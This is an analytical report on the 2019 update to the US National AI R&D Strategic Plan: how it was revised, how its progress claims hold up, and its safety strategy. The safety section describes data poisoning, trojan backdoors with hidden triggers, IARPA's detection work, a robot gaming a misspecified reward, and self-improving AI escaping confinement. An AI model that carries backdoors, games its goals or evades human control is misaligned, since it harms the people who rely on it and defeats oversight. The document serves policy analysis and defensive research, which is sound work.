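# The 2019 Update to the US National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan

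## What is the plan, and why was it revised in 2019?

The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan sets out the White House's priorities for federally funded research on artificial intelligence (AI). The Obama administration published the first edition in October 2016, and the Trump administration published a revision on 21 June 2019. Both editions cover research that federal agencies do themselves and research they pay others, such as universities, to do. The 2016 plan had seven priority areas, called strategies. The 2019 update kept all seven and added an eighth, on partnerships between the government and outside organizations.

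### The 2016 plan

The executive branch coordinates science policy across its agencies mainly through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC). The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President, manages the council. One of the council's subcommittees runs the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal research on computing.

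In May 2016 the administration announced a new NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and AI, and on 15 June that subcommittee told NITRD to write a research plan. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Jason Matheny, director of IARPA, the intelligence services' research agency, co-chaired the task force that wrote it. Other members came from agencies including NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the National Security Agency and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They finished in about four months, and NITRD gives the release date as 12 October 2016.

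The resulting plan, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), argues for federal funding of AI research that companies will not pay for. The task force expected industry to keep increasing its spending on AI but to underfund some important research because the results are public goods. Many people benefit from such research, but no single firm can capture enough of the benefit to justify the cost. The task force therefore wanted federal money to go to fields of social importance without a consumer market, such as public health and criminal justice, and to long-term research with no foreseeable profit. It cited the World Wide Web and deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) as precedents, tracing the foundations of both to the 1960s, more than 30 years before either produced significant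 returns. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research on AI-related technologies in 2015, and the task force thought that better coordination would make such spending more effective.

The seven strategies were:

1. Long-term investment: pay for the next generation of AI, including risky work that may take a decade or more to bear fruit.
2. Human-AI collaboration: learn how to build systems that work well with people.
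3. Ethical, legal and societal implications: study them, and find ways to design systems that respect law and social norms.
4. Safety and security: find ways to make sure that systems will operate safely and under control before they come into wide use.
5. Shared datasets and environments: build good public resources for training and testing AI, and open them to researchers.
6. Standards and benchmarks: develop the means to measure and compare AI systems.
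7. Workforce: find out how many AI researchers the country has and how many it will need.

In the plan's diagram, Strategies 1 and 2 contain the main areas of research, and Strategies 3 to 7 are foundations for all of that research. The strategies are not numbered in order of priority.

### From the 2018 summit to the 2019 release

The revision followed the creation of a new Select Committee on AI within the NSTC. Michael Kratsios, the President's deputy assistant for technology policy, announced the committee on 10 May 2018 at a White House summit on AI for more than 100 officials, researchers and executives. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)'s *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) lists OSTP, NSF and DARPA as the committee's chairs and the government's most senior research officials as its members.

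The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) sets out a new three-tier structure with the Select Committee at the top. The committee provides strategic direction and advises the administration on priorities that cross agency lines. Below it, the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI, which dates from 2016, carries out the committee's instructions and is responsible for maintaining the plan. The AI R&D Interagency Working Group, a group of program managers and technical experts under NITRD, reports to the subcommittee. It helps agencies coordinate their programs, and each year it reports government-wide spending on AI research in a supplement to the President's budget. NITRD had no such group for AI when the first plan came out, and the council presented the new structure as carrying out a 2016 recommendation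 on coordination.

In the letter at the front of the update, Kratsios wrote that in August 2018 the administration directed the Select Committee to refresh the plan. The introduction says the revision began in September, with the call for public comments. The National Science Foundation published that call on NITRD's behalf on 26 September and gave the public a month to reply. The call, *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018), asked whether the plan should change and, if so, how. By Kratsios's account, the administration had already ordered a refresh, so only how to change the plan was still undecided.

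According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018), the Select Committee discussed a summary of the comments at its second meeting, on 30 November. It also instructed the two lower tiers on how to draft the new version and track how agencies carried it out. President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI, on 11 February 2019, about six months after the revision began in August. The update was finished in June.

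Officials justified the revision by the speed of the field and the amount of money flowing into it, not by a finding that the 2016 priorities were wrong. The National Science Foundation notice cited heavy investment by companies and government, and a wish for the plan to reflect current priorities. Kratsios wrote that the government must keep re-examining its priorities so that its spending does not needlessly duplicate industry's. The introduction also cites "a rapidly evolving international AI landscape", and other countries had by then issued their own plans.

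### What the executive order required

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) launched the American AI Initiative, its program for keeping the country's lead in AI. NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) page presents the update as support for that initiative, but the order neither mentions the strategic plan nor requires a new version. The order and the update are connected through the Select Committee, which was already working on the plan when the order made it coordinator of the initiative.

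The new passages for Strategies 1, 3, 5 and 6 quote the order, and the one-sentence summary of Strategy 8 closely follows the wording of the order's first objective.

It requires the heads of agencies that perform or fund AI research to consider AI a research priority, as far as it suits their missions, when they plan spending for fiscal year 2020 and later. They must budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization", but they decide what that amount is. Each year, within 90 days of receiving their appropriations, they must list the programs to which the priority applies and estimate the spending on each. They send this information through NITRD to OSTP and to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency budgets.

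All agencies must review their datasets and models for ways to give outside researchers more access while protecting privacy and security. OMB had 90 days to ask the public which federal data most needed opening up or improving. The heads of six agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Energy, must give AI work priority on high-performance computers "to the extent appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The Select Committee had 180 days to recommend ways to make cloud computing easier to use in federally funded AI research.

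The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, 180 days to write a plan for federal involvement in technical standards for reliable and trustworthy AI systems. That deadline fell in August 2019, after the update came out. On training, it required agencies that give educational grants to consider AI a priority area within their existing fellowship and service programs, with preference for American citizens where the law permits.

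### What force the plan has

Neither the order nor the plan provided funding. Section 10 of the order makes everything in it "subject to the availability of appropriations", which Congress grants. Lewis-Burke Associates' *White House Releases Updated Strategic Plan for AI R&D* (2019), a briefing for academic researchers written within a week of the release, also notes that the order urges more investment in AI research without calling for additional funding.

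Kratsios wrote that the update provides "an expectation for the overall portfolio" of federal AI research but does not define research agendas for agencies. The 2016 task force had explained more fully that the plan sets objectives for the executive branch as a whole, and that each agency pursues its own priorities within them, as its mission, legal authority and budget allow. An agency can therefore fund nothing under Strategy 6, for example, without breaking a rule. Both editions call for detailed roadmaps to fill in the rest, without assigning an author or a deadline.

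The plan's influence therefore depends on the people who draw up budgets. An agency can cite one of the plan's strategies to justify a request, and OMB or OSTP can use the list of strategies to look for gaps. The order's annual reports include some of the figures those offices would need to do this, but the order doesn't require agencies to break their spending down by strategy.

The update is also limited to research. The National Science and Technology Council stated that the plan does not recommend policy or regulation for the governance or deployment of AI, although research would inform such rules. The administration dealt with regulation separately, in Section 6 of the order, which gave OMB 180 days to issue guidance to agencies on regulatory and non-regulatory approaches and told it to consider ways of reducing barriers to the use of AI. The 2016 plan also set no policy on the use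 of AI, and it left the effects on jobs to the President's economic advisers. When either edition calls for AI systems that are safe or explainable, it is proposing research for the government to fund and places no requirements on developers.

### How the 2019 document is put together

Lewis-Burke Associates called the update "a modified version" of the 2016 plan, and its layout supports that description. Kratsios's letter, the executive summary and the introduction are new. The 2016 overview of the research strategy follows, with minor edits. The section on each of the seven original strategies opens with a shaded box containing the text written for 2019, alongside a sidebar listing recent agency programs in the area. The 2016 text appears unchanged below the box. Strategy 8 is entirely new.

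Anyone who quotes the 2019 edition has to check whether a sentence dates from 2016 or 2019. The edition repeats, unchanged, the 2016 statement that most AI researchers believe general AI, meaning systems with the flexibility of human intelligence, "is still decades away". The National Science and Technology Council acknowledged that some of the original details might be out of date, but it made only light corrections. For instance, it changed a "recent" report to a "2012" report and added a footnote saying that an engineering society had withdrawn from a robotics competition.

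The executive summary departs further from the original. It keeps the titles of the seven strategies but changes the descriptions under them. The 2016 summary of Strategy 2 began with the prediction that most AI systems would collaborate with humans "rather than replace" them, which the 2019 summary omits. Under Strategy 7, the stated goal changed from a better understanding of workforce demand to better opportunities to develop the workforce, a shift from study to action.

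The 2019 update dropped several parts of the National Science and Technology Council's 2016 text. It cut the sections on the plan's purpose and desired outcome, and with them the general argument about public goods, although the reprinted overview still says that the priorities are areas industry is unlikely to address on its own. It also cut a long section on AI's possible benefits to farming, finance, medicine, law and other fields, and four boxed case studies of federally backed research, including one on the DARPA program behind Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

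The 2019 update also dropped the chapter on the current state of AI. That chapter divided the field's history into a wave of hand-written rules, a wave of machine learning, and a possible third wave of systems that can explain themselves and generalize across tasks. It also included charts of journal articles on deep learning by country, and the task force concluded from them that the United States no longer led the world in the number of publications.

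The 2016 plan ended with a chapter of two recommendations, one on coordinating research and one on studying the workforce, both involving work by NITRD. The 2019 edition omits this chapter.

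## How did the review judge progress since 2016?

The reviewers concluded that the seven priorities of 2016 were still the right ones, but did not measure how far federal research had progressed on each. The 2019 update describes changes in the field and lists programs agencies were running, but the 2016 plan had set no targets or dates to compare these with.

### How the review worked

The Select Committee and the two groups below it drew on public comments and on assessments by federal agencies. In its notice, the National Science Foundation asked how the plan should change and invited comments on the strategies' "past or future implementation", so respondents could also say how well agencies had carried out the plan. Each response could be up to ten pages long.

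The National Science and Technology Council counted "nearly 50" responses, and NITRD lists 46, two of them from IBM. Most came from professional societies, technology companies and universities. The agencies that perform or fund AI research made their own assessments. The council reported these views together with the public's, so a reader can't tell what any one agency thought of its own record.

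An unsigned summary written after the update came out, *Trends in Responses to the RFI*, gives a fuller picture of the public comments. The privacy group EPIC, itself a respondent, later obtained it through a freedom-of-information request. It covers 42 of the responses. Nine respondents raised bias in algorithms, nine raised the needs of the AI research workforce, and five raised explainability, a system's ability to give understandable reasons for its results. The council's own account is similar but gives more weight to requests for research into applying AI in fields such as manufacturing, health care and weather forecasting.

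The council reported one test of the 2016 strategies. Several respondents from the public and the government had reaffirmed each of them, and nobody had asked to remove one. The notes in *Trends in Responses to the RFI* record no such request either. This is good evidence that the priorities had support but very little evidence of progress, because a strategy could pass the test even if agencies had done nothing under it. Someone who thinks that AI systems still can't explain their decisions will want research on the problem to continue, and may want it even more if the earlier programs failed. Many respondents also did AI research or represented people who did, so they had little reason to ask the government to stop funding a whole area of it.

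MITRE (2022), a nonprofit company that runs research centers for the government, told the White House that the 2019 plan "remains valid today". It took this as a sign that the government had picked research areas that were important and "difficult to solve". That may well be right, but it also means that the problems still in the plan because of their difficulty have not been solved.

Some of the reviewers had worked on the 2016 plan themselves. Lynne Parker, who co-chaired the task force behind that plan, had moved to OSTP by 2019. There she co-chaired the subcommittee responsible for the plan and served on the team that wrote the update. Of that team's 22 members, six also appear in the 2016 plan as task force members, contributors or officials overseeing the work. They already knew why the first plan took the form it did, but they were less independent than an outside evaluator would have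 been, and the update contains no outside evaluation.

### What the council found under each strategy

The council twice called the 2016 plan "prescient". In the introduction, it did so because other countries had since issued their own plans. Under Strategy 3, on ethical, legal and societal implications, it praised the 2016 task force for identifying privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability as research themes, and pointed to the conferences on these subjects that had flourished since. Both remarks concern the choice of topics. The second is generous even as praise for foresight, because people were already discussing the problem in 2016. The task force itself wrote that year that "many concerns have been voiced" about error and misuse in algorithms that rely on large amounts of data.

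On long-term research (Strategy 1), the council described powerful new capabilities, mostly from machine learning applied to well-defined tasks such as classifying genetic sequences and grading cancers. It added that these advances had taken decades of research, which means a plan less than three years old can't have produced them. It also admitted that people still had limited ability to analyze the decisions of AI systems and measure their accuracy and reliability. Besides more work on machine learning, it wanted research in areas such as commonsense reasoning, planning and knowledge representation.

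On human-AI collaboration (Strategy 2), the council mostly cited signs of interest in the field. A workshop on human computation and crowdsourcing had grown into a major international conference, and the main American society for AI research had chosen human-AI collaboration as the emerging topic for its 2018 meeting. The council also saw more attention to the future of work. It didn't report that people and AI systems worked together better than in 2016, and it described designing human ethics and values into such systems as an open research problem.

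Under Strategy 5, on shared data, the council found that researchers needed more public datasets for particular fields, such as medicine. Worries about bias and about leaks of private information had also grown since 2016. Researchers had begun to address the privacy concern. One method lets a neural network work on encrypted data without decrypting it, and another puts a numerical limit on how much a trained system can reveal about any person in its data. The council warned that many datasets would be of limited use for AI unless someone paid to label and organize them. It also saw a national need to study and invest in shared computing power, since large datasets are of little use to researchers who can't process them.

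The council admitted a shortfall most plainly under Strategy 6, which covers standards and benchmarks. A standard is an agreed specification for a technology, and a benchmark is a test that produces a score. The council wrote that work on AI standards had outpaced the launch of new benchmarks and evaluations since 2016, especially for trustworthiness. The 2016 task force had asked for ways to measure explainability and unintended bias, but three years later most available benchmarks still measured how accurately a system did its task or how fast its hardware and software ran.

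On the workforce (Strategy 7), the council reported that demand for AI researchers had grown rapidly. Universities were struggling to keep up with student interest while companies hired away their teachers. The council cited a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that jobs for computer and information scientists and engineers, a much broader category than AI research, would grow by 19% between 2016 and 2026, almost three times the average for all occupations.

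### How far the agency sidebars support the claim of progress

The sidebars are the nearest thing in the update to a record of what agencies did. Each of the six for these strategies opens with a statement that agencies have "initiated" programs or efforts since the 2016 plan came out. For the plan to deserve credit for a program, the program must at least have begun after October 2016. Several entries fail that test or leave the answer unclear:

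| Program in the sidebars | Strategy | When it began |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation funding for basic AI research | 1 | Before the plan; the foundation "has continued" it |
| DARPA's AI Next campaign | 1 | Announced in September 2018, but includes existing programs |
| National Institutes of Health research on language processing | 2 | "Ongoing", with no start date |
| DARPA's Explainable AI program | 3 | Call for proposals in August 2016, research from 2017 |
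| Department of Transportation driving study | 5 | Recorded its trips between 2010 and 2013 |
| New track in a Department of Energy graduate fellowship | 7 | 2018 |

The driving study most clearly fails to show progress since 2016, because its recording finished years before the plan was written. The study was part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2) and used cameras, radar and other sensors to record more than 5.4 million trips by more than 3,400 drivers. Researchers can use the data to train and test AI, so it does belong under a strategy on shared data.

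DARPA's Explainable AI program is a closer case. It aimed to produce machine-learning techniques whose results people could understand, without losing much predictive accuracy. The 2016 task force had noted that methods with built-in explanations, such as decision trees, were generally less accurate than opaque ones such as deep learning. The research started after the plan came out, so "initiated" is defensible. But DARPA had already designed the program and asked for proposals two months before publication. A DARPA official, John Launchbury, also sat on the task force. The agency's plans may therefore have shaped the 2016 text, but the text can't have been the reason for the program.

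Even if the dates had been right, a reader would still need some sign that DARPA acted because of the plan, such as a budget request that cited it, and the sidebar has none. The entry also contains no results, only a description of what the program "aims to create". To show progress on explainability, the council would have needed something like a comparison of accuracy between the new techniques and opaque ones, or an experiment on whether the explanations helped people spot a system's mistakes.

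The other sidebar figures have a similar weakness. The General Services Administration's public websites held over 246,000 datasets and pieces of code, and the language-processing research drew on 96.3 million facts extracted from medical literature. These are 2019 totals, and without the 2016 totals they don't show how much agencies had added. The Strategy 6 sidebar lists NIST's work in standards bodies and international forums but no new benchmark, which fits the council's own admission.

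Some entries in the sidebar do date from after the 2016 plan. In 2018, the Department of Energy added its fellowship track for students of applied mathematics, statistics or computer science, and the National Science Foundation began giving priority to computational and data-enabled science in some of its graduate fellowships. Both changes fit the plan's aims, but they could also have come from the general excitement about AI and data in those years. The sidebar doesn't include the number of students who benefited.

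### What happened to the two recommendations of 2016

Progress was easier to judge on the 2016 plan's two recommendations than on its strategies, because each recommendation called for a specific piece of work. The first called for agencies to develop an "implementation framework" through NITRD. The National Science and Technology Council wanted the framework to reflect each agency's priorities and help agencies coordinate their work on the plan's research challenges. The framework might then lead to new funding programs. The council also suggested that NITRD consider forming a working group on AI.

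In 2019 the council presented the three-tier committee structure as the framework. This was partly fair, because the working group now existed and the Select Committee gave AI more senior attention than before. But the middle tier, the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI, dated from May 2016, five months before the recommendation. The committees are a means of producing the kind of framework described in 2016, but the update doesn't match agencies to research challenges or identify the gaps between their programs.

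The second recommendation was for NITRD to study the size of the AI research workforce, the number of people in training, and how supply compared with demand. The 2019 update reports no such study and reprints the 2016 sentence that "no official AI workforce data currently exist". The reprint alone is weak evidence that the data were still missing, since the council left nearly all of the old text unchanged. But the council did add footnotes elsewhere to correct outdated details, and it added none here. The new text relies on the broad projection for computer scientists and on studies by outside groups.

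According to *Trends in Responses to the RFI*, the American Medical Informatics Association asked the government to develop an implementation framework and to study what a robust AI research workforce would need. These requests repeat the two 2016 recommendations almost word for word, so the association seems to have regarded both tasks as unfinished.

### MITRE's proposal for a stricter plan

MITRE (2018) made the most detailed proposal for making progress measurable. It supported all seven strategies and called the 2016 plan "technically accurate", but thought the wording had limited the plan's effect. It objected especially to the statement that agencies would continue to pursue their own priorities, which it thought left the NSTC following, analyzing and reporting on research instead of driving it. MITRE pointed out that the order setting out the NSTC's functions lists advising on agencies'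 research budgets as one of them. It argued that over the previous 25 years the council had been most effective when it wrote firm government-wide plans and White House budget staff enforced them.

MITRE proposed five changes:

- Turn each strategy into specific outcomes that the government intends to achieve.
- Give each outcome a lead agency and supporting agencies.
- Have the Select Committee track progress regularly and report it to OSTP and OMB.
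- Direct agencies to support the plan in their research budgets.
- Announce that OSTP and OMB will check budget requests for that support.

Under Strategy 6, for example, the outcome might have been a public benchmark for unintended bias, led by NIST and due by the end of 2018. The Select Committee would have reviewed progress each year, and OMB would have checked whether NIST's budget request funded the work. The 2019 reviewers could then have reported whether the benchmark existed and, if not, whether the cause was a lack of money or a scientific problem.

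Others wanted parts of the same arrangement. *Trends in Responses to the RFI* records that the medical informatics association asked for cabinet departments to report annually on their contributions to the plan, and that Microsoft wanted agency budgets to match the stated priorities. The government had already raised the idea of tracking in the letter that accompanied the 2016 plan, in which the two chairs of the National Science and Technology Council's computing subcommittee wrote that the plan could be used "to track the progress" of investments.

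The council still kept the looser form, with reasonable arguments in its favor. The Software & Information Industry Association argued that the plan should not mandate research plans for agencies. Agencies answer to Congress for their money and have very different missions. The weather service wants better storm warnings, for example, while the Department of Veterans Affairs wants to link medical and genetic records. Agencies probably know better than a White House committee which research would help. Basic research is also hard to schedule, and an agency that had to deliver outcomes by a deadline might choose safe projects over important ones. Anduril, a defense technology company, similarly favored a guiding thesis over detailed requirements in government purchasing.

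These objections are strongest for Strategy 1, because nobody can promise a discovery by a given date. They are much weaker for datasets, benchmarks and a workforce study, which agencies can plan and deliver. The council could have set outcomes for those without setting any for basic research. It could also have tracked progress without telling any agency what to study. The February 2019 executive order did part of what MITRE wanted by making AI a budget priority and requiring agencies to report their spending, but the update assigns no outcomes and names no lead agencies.

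### What the Progress Report and the spending figures added

On 20 November 2019, five months after the update, the White House published a separate account of federal AI research since 2016. It called the account the "first periodic compilation" of such work in a press release reproduced on UC Davis' *Federal Progress Report on Advancing AI R&D* (2019) page. The account covers 23 agencies, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. It is organized by strategy, then by sector of the economy, and then by agency, according to the page for NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report*. This makes it a much broader inventory than the sidebars, and useful for finding out which agency was working on what.

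The report is weaker as a measure of results. Its compilers described the entries as "highlights", and NITRD describes the contents in the government's data catalog as "current trends and examples". A selection of highlights doesn't show how many programs failed or which parts of a strategy no agency took up. The report also sorts three years of work under the eight strategies of June 2019, although most of that work was under way before the eighth strategy existed. One of its main messages is that federal investments have produced breakthroughs that are "revolutionizing our society for the better". Examples can illustrate that claim, but the strategies had no targets to test it against.

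The 2019 update includes no total for federal spending on AI research. The 2016 plan put spending for 2015 at $1.1 billion, excluding classified research. The first later official figure came in a White House fact sheet of May 2018, which reported growth of over 40% since 2015. MITRE calculated that this brought the total to just over $1.5 billion. In September 2019 NITRD published its first budget figures for AI as a separate category, with about $970 million in requests for fiscal year 2020. This amount can't be compared directly with either of the earlier ones, because it leaves out defense research and counts money requested rather than spent.

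The 40% increase is probably real, but the plan can't have caused all of it, because growth since 2015 includes fiscal year 2016, which ended before the plan came out. The figure also isn't broken down by strategy, so it doesn't show whether any of the new money went to the benchmarks that the council found lacking.

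## What did the update say about AI safety?

The 2019 update kept nearly all of the 2016 text on safety and security (Strategy 4) and added about a page above it. The new text is mostly about people attacking AI systems. The old text also covers systems that fail without being attacked, and ends with a paragraph on AI that rewrites its own software. The update reprinted that paragraph unchanged and reported no work on such AI.

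### What stayed from 2016

The task force that wrote the 2016 plan for NITRD began with a requirement. Before an AI system comes into wide use, people need assurance that it will operate safely, securely and "in a controlled manner". Citing a 2015 presentation on the Defense Department's work on autonomous systems, the task force gave four reasons why this is difficult:

- Complex and uncertain environments: a system may face more situations than anyone can test, including some that its designers never considered.
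- Emergent behavior: a system that keeps learning after its release, without supervision, may come to behave in ways that are hard to predict.
- Goal misspecification: people struggle to turn what they want into computer instructions, so the programmed goal may differ from the intended one. If programmers reward a cleaning robot for each piece of dirt it picks up, for example, it may learn to tip the dirt out and collect it again.
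- Human-machine interactions: people respond to a system in different ways, and some of their responses may make it less safe.

The task force wanted more research in five areas. The first was explainable systems, because doctors, for instance, need reasons to justify a diagnosis. The second was trust, since it thought people trust complex systems that they can observe, audit and take back control of. The third was verification that a system meets its formal specification and validation that it meets the user's needs, which it can fail to do if the specification is wrong. The fourth was security against attacks, such as prosthetics that fool a face-recognition system. The fifth was long-term safety and value alignment, which means matching a system's goals to those of the people it serves.

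The council's only cut to this section was a case study of NASA software that detects anomalies in spacecraft data. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing the software on a military transport plane and almost immediately saved ten times that amount through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. The case study was the strategy's only example of a safety method with a measured benefit.

### What the update box added

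The National Science and Technology Council reported that scientists understood AI safety and security much better than in 2016, but that much of the new knowledge consisted of new problems. It was now clearer how an attacker could make an AI system do, learn or reveal the wrong thing. The council gave an example of each:

- An adversarial example makes a system do the wrong thing. It is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the system misreads it.
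- Data poisoning makes a system learn the wrong thing, because the attacker has corrupted its training data.
- Model inversion makes a system reveal the wrong thing. The attacker uses a trained system's responses to reconstruct private information from its training data.

The council wrote that technical solutions to these problems "remain elusive", but it gave no figures on how often the attacks succeeded or how well existing defenses worked.

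The council wanted developers to consider safety throughout a system's life, from design and data collection to testing, deployment and monitoring. It worried that the phrase "safety by design" might suggest that only designers were responsible. It also pointed out that any system with an AI component inherits that component's weaknesses. Even small error rates can matter a great deal. For example, a security filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages will raise 1,000 false alarms for every million it checks.

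In the box, the council predicted that AI systems would become more complex as their capabilities grew, making it harder to check that they worked correctly and kept information private. It said methods for creating, evaluating, deploying and containing AI safely therefore had to "scale to match the capability and complexity of AI", and it called for new metrics and benchmarks for "increasingly powerful systems".

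The 2019 update also called for algorithms with provable guarantees against whole classes of attackers, such as a mathematical proof that changing an image by less than a certain amount cannot alter the system's answer. Unlike ordinary testing, such a proof also covers attacks nobody has tried yet. But proving that a system meets its specification doesn't help when the specification is wrong, so these techniques don't solve the problem of goal misspecification from the 2016 plan.

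### The paragraph on self-improving AI

Strategy 4 ends with a paragraph headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment", which is word for word the same in both editions. It concerns "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. The process is recursive because each improved version might be better at making the next one. The paragraph calls for research with four aims:

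- Self-monitoring: build systems that check whether their behavior is still consistent with their designers' original goals. This matters most after a system has changed itself, because the version that people tested is no longer the one running.
- Confinement: find ways to prevent a system's release while people are still evaluating it. Running it on computers with no outside connection is one example.
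- Value learning: enable a system to infer what its users value or intend, for instance from their choices, so that it doesn't depend entirely on a goal that a programmer wrote down.
- Values that resist self-modification: design a system's values so that there is a proof that they will survive when it rewrites its own software.

The aims depend on one another. Locking in a system's values is safe only if it has learned the right ones, because otherwise the mistake is locked in too. Self-monitoring also requires someone to state the original goals precisely enough for a machine to check its behavior against them, which the task force had already described as difficult.

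The new box reports no progress on any of the four aims. The closest it comes is the word "containment" in the sentence about scale. The Progress Report of November 2019 covers research under Strategy 4, but NITRD's description of that report doesn't mention the four aims. Agencies may have funded relevant work under another name, since research on human-AI collaboration could include inferring what users want. Even so, the council could have said whether anyone was pursuing these aims, but it left the 2016 wording without comment.

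### What the agencies in the sidebar did

Two of the five entries in the Strategy 4 sidebar are not research programs. One is Department of Transportation guidance on automated vehicles, published in October 2018 to help bring them safely into the transportation system. By May 2019, fourteen companies had released voluntary assessments of how they would build safety into the design and testing of automated driving. The assessments could be useful to the public, but they describe the companies' own intentions, and the sidebar mentions no independent check. The other is a Defense Department commitment to "leading in military ethics and AI safety", one of five main actions in its AI strategy. The sidebar lists no research project for this commitment.

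The remaining three entries are research programs on attacks, and they correspond fairly well to the three problems in the box. IARPA announced two of them in December 2018. Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS) aimed to protect private information in training data. Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) was about hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a system, often by poisoning its training data. DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019. According to Route Fifty's *Identifying Trojans in AI* (2019), GARD aimed to create machine-learning models that could withstand a wide range of attacks.

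All three were too new to have produced results by June 2019. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives 25 July 2019 as the deadline for research proposals, a month after the update came out. The sidebar's claim that agencies had "initiated" such efforts is correct, but IARPA had not yet chosen TrojAI's researchers.

TrojAI's final report, published in January 2026, shows how hard these problems turned out to be. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden flaw that makes an AI system misbehave only when a trigger appears. IARPA gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker trains it to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian, and it passes ordinary tests because the patch seldom appears in them. Cleaning the training data is often impractical, since developers use huge public datasets and adapt models that other people have trained. The program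 therefore looked for ways to inspect a finished model. Research teams built detectors, and NIST and other testers ran them on models the teams had not seen.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods of detecting trojans. Weight analysis searches a model's internal numbers for statistical anomalies without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, because a trojan's traces become too faint to detect in large ones. Trigger inversion works backward to find the input that sets off the bad behavior. It takes far more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful method in the program's contests, especially as the models grew. Detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams had to do a lot of new work for each type of system.

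In 2022 IARPA extended the program to cover removing trojans as well as detecting them. The teams could reduce the threat, but Reese and colleagues call complete removal without harm to normal performance "an unsolved scientific problem". They also found that models can develop similar weaknesses with no attacker involved. For example, a model might learn to recognize cows by the grass behind them, and someone could later exploit that shortcut. This makes it harder to distinguish a sabotaged model from one that is merely flawed, so some detection methods may also help find ordinary safety problems.

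The outlook for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, is worse. Reese and colleagues describe these models as a "security crisis". There are too many possible text inputs to search, and the trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. They conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for such models and would need an infeasible amount of computing. Their account of what failed is credible because they include the program's own manager, testers and research teams, who had good reason to present the program as a success. The council said in 2019 that safety methods must keep pace with AI's capability, but detection methods did not keep pace with large language models.

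SAILS and GARD did not quickly solve the problems they worked on either. Four years after the update, the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) still called for better defenses against manipulated inputs and model inversion. None of the three programs was designed to deal with self-improving AI.

### What respondents asked for

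OpenAI, then a research company with no mass-market product, was one of three organizations that made notable requests on safety in response to the 2018 call for comments. It wanted the government to prioritize investment in AI safety research, according to *Trends in Responses to the RFI*. It also asked for investment in AI talent and more attention to "dual use", meaning that the same technology can be used for good or harm. Jack Clark, who submitted the response, had recently raised related subjects in Congress. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) concentrated on ethics, the workforce, and the measurement and forecasting of AI.

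OpenAI's main request had little, if any, visible effect on the update. The council wrote that safety and security must be "an important part" of federal AI research, but it didn't rank safety above the other strategies or propose a share of spending for it. The executive summary mentions calls for more attention to trustworthy AI, but several other respondents had asked for trustworthy systems, so the mention may not be due to OpenAI. The Strategy 4 text doesn't discuss dual use.

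The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2018) had more visible influence. It wanted the government to help create and fund a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", which would learn from how other engineers prevent accidents. The council recommended borrowing "existing practices in safety engineering" from other fields, a phrase AAAI had also used, though it did not propose a new discipline. Both texts also refer to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems" in this context, so the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

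The council disagreed with AAAI's view that losing control of an AI system was "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system. It held that AI has problems of its own that need new techniques. The council's view seems better for systems that learn, because engineers can inspect the rules they wrote for an autopilot but can't work out a neural network's behavior from its internal numbers in the same way. AAAI partly conceded this elsewhere in its response, saying that systems that keep learning after deployment will need new verification methods and perhaps the ability to monitor themselves.

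AAAI also suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could still oversee them. It gave high-speed financial trading as an example of a dangerous race. Strategy 4 contains no such limit. On long-term risks, AAAI said most AI researchers doubted the prospect of "superintelligent AI", and it warned against curtailing research because of "false perceptions of threat". It didn't ask the council to remove the paragraph on self-improvement, but its skepticism may help explain why the council didn't expand it, although the council gave no reason.

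The privacy group EPIC made the most demanding request. Its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018) asked the National Science Foundation to adopt the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, a set of twelve principles that more than 250 organizations and experts had endorsed. The last principle, the "termination obligation", requires any institution that has set up an AI system to shut it down if human control is no longer possible.

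The plan could not impose a duty to shut systems down, because it covered only research. Such a duty would apply to hospitals, companies and police forces that use AI, whether or not they do any research. Imposing it would require a law, a regulation or at least a condition in a contract or grant.

However, EPIC also asked for research on tools to determine when people had lost control of a system, and on how much autonomy is appropriate for different uses. An institution can't obey a termination rule unless it knows when the rule applies. The council could have included this research without recommending any regulation, but the new text doesn't include it. The closest passages, on self-monitoring and on systems from which a user can recover control, were already in the earlier plan.

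On the day of the release, EPIC's *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019) listed safety and security among the priorities carried forward from 2016 and noted that EPIC had recommended the guidelines. EPIC (2022) proposed the guidelines again, including the termination obligation, when the government was preparing the next edition.

### The long-term paragraph after 2019

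The Biden administration rewrote Strategy 4 in 2023 and divided it into building safe AI and securing AI. It asked how much testing is enough before deploying a system whose behavior varies or that nobody can fully explain. It also endorsed "Safety by Design", the phrase the council had thought misleading in 2019.

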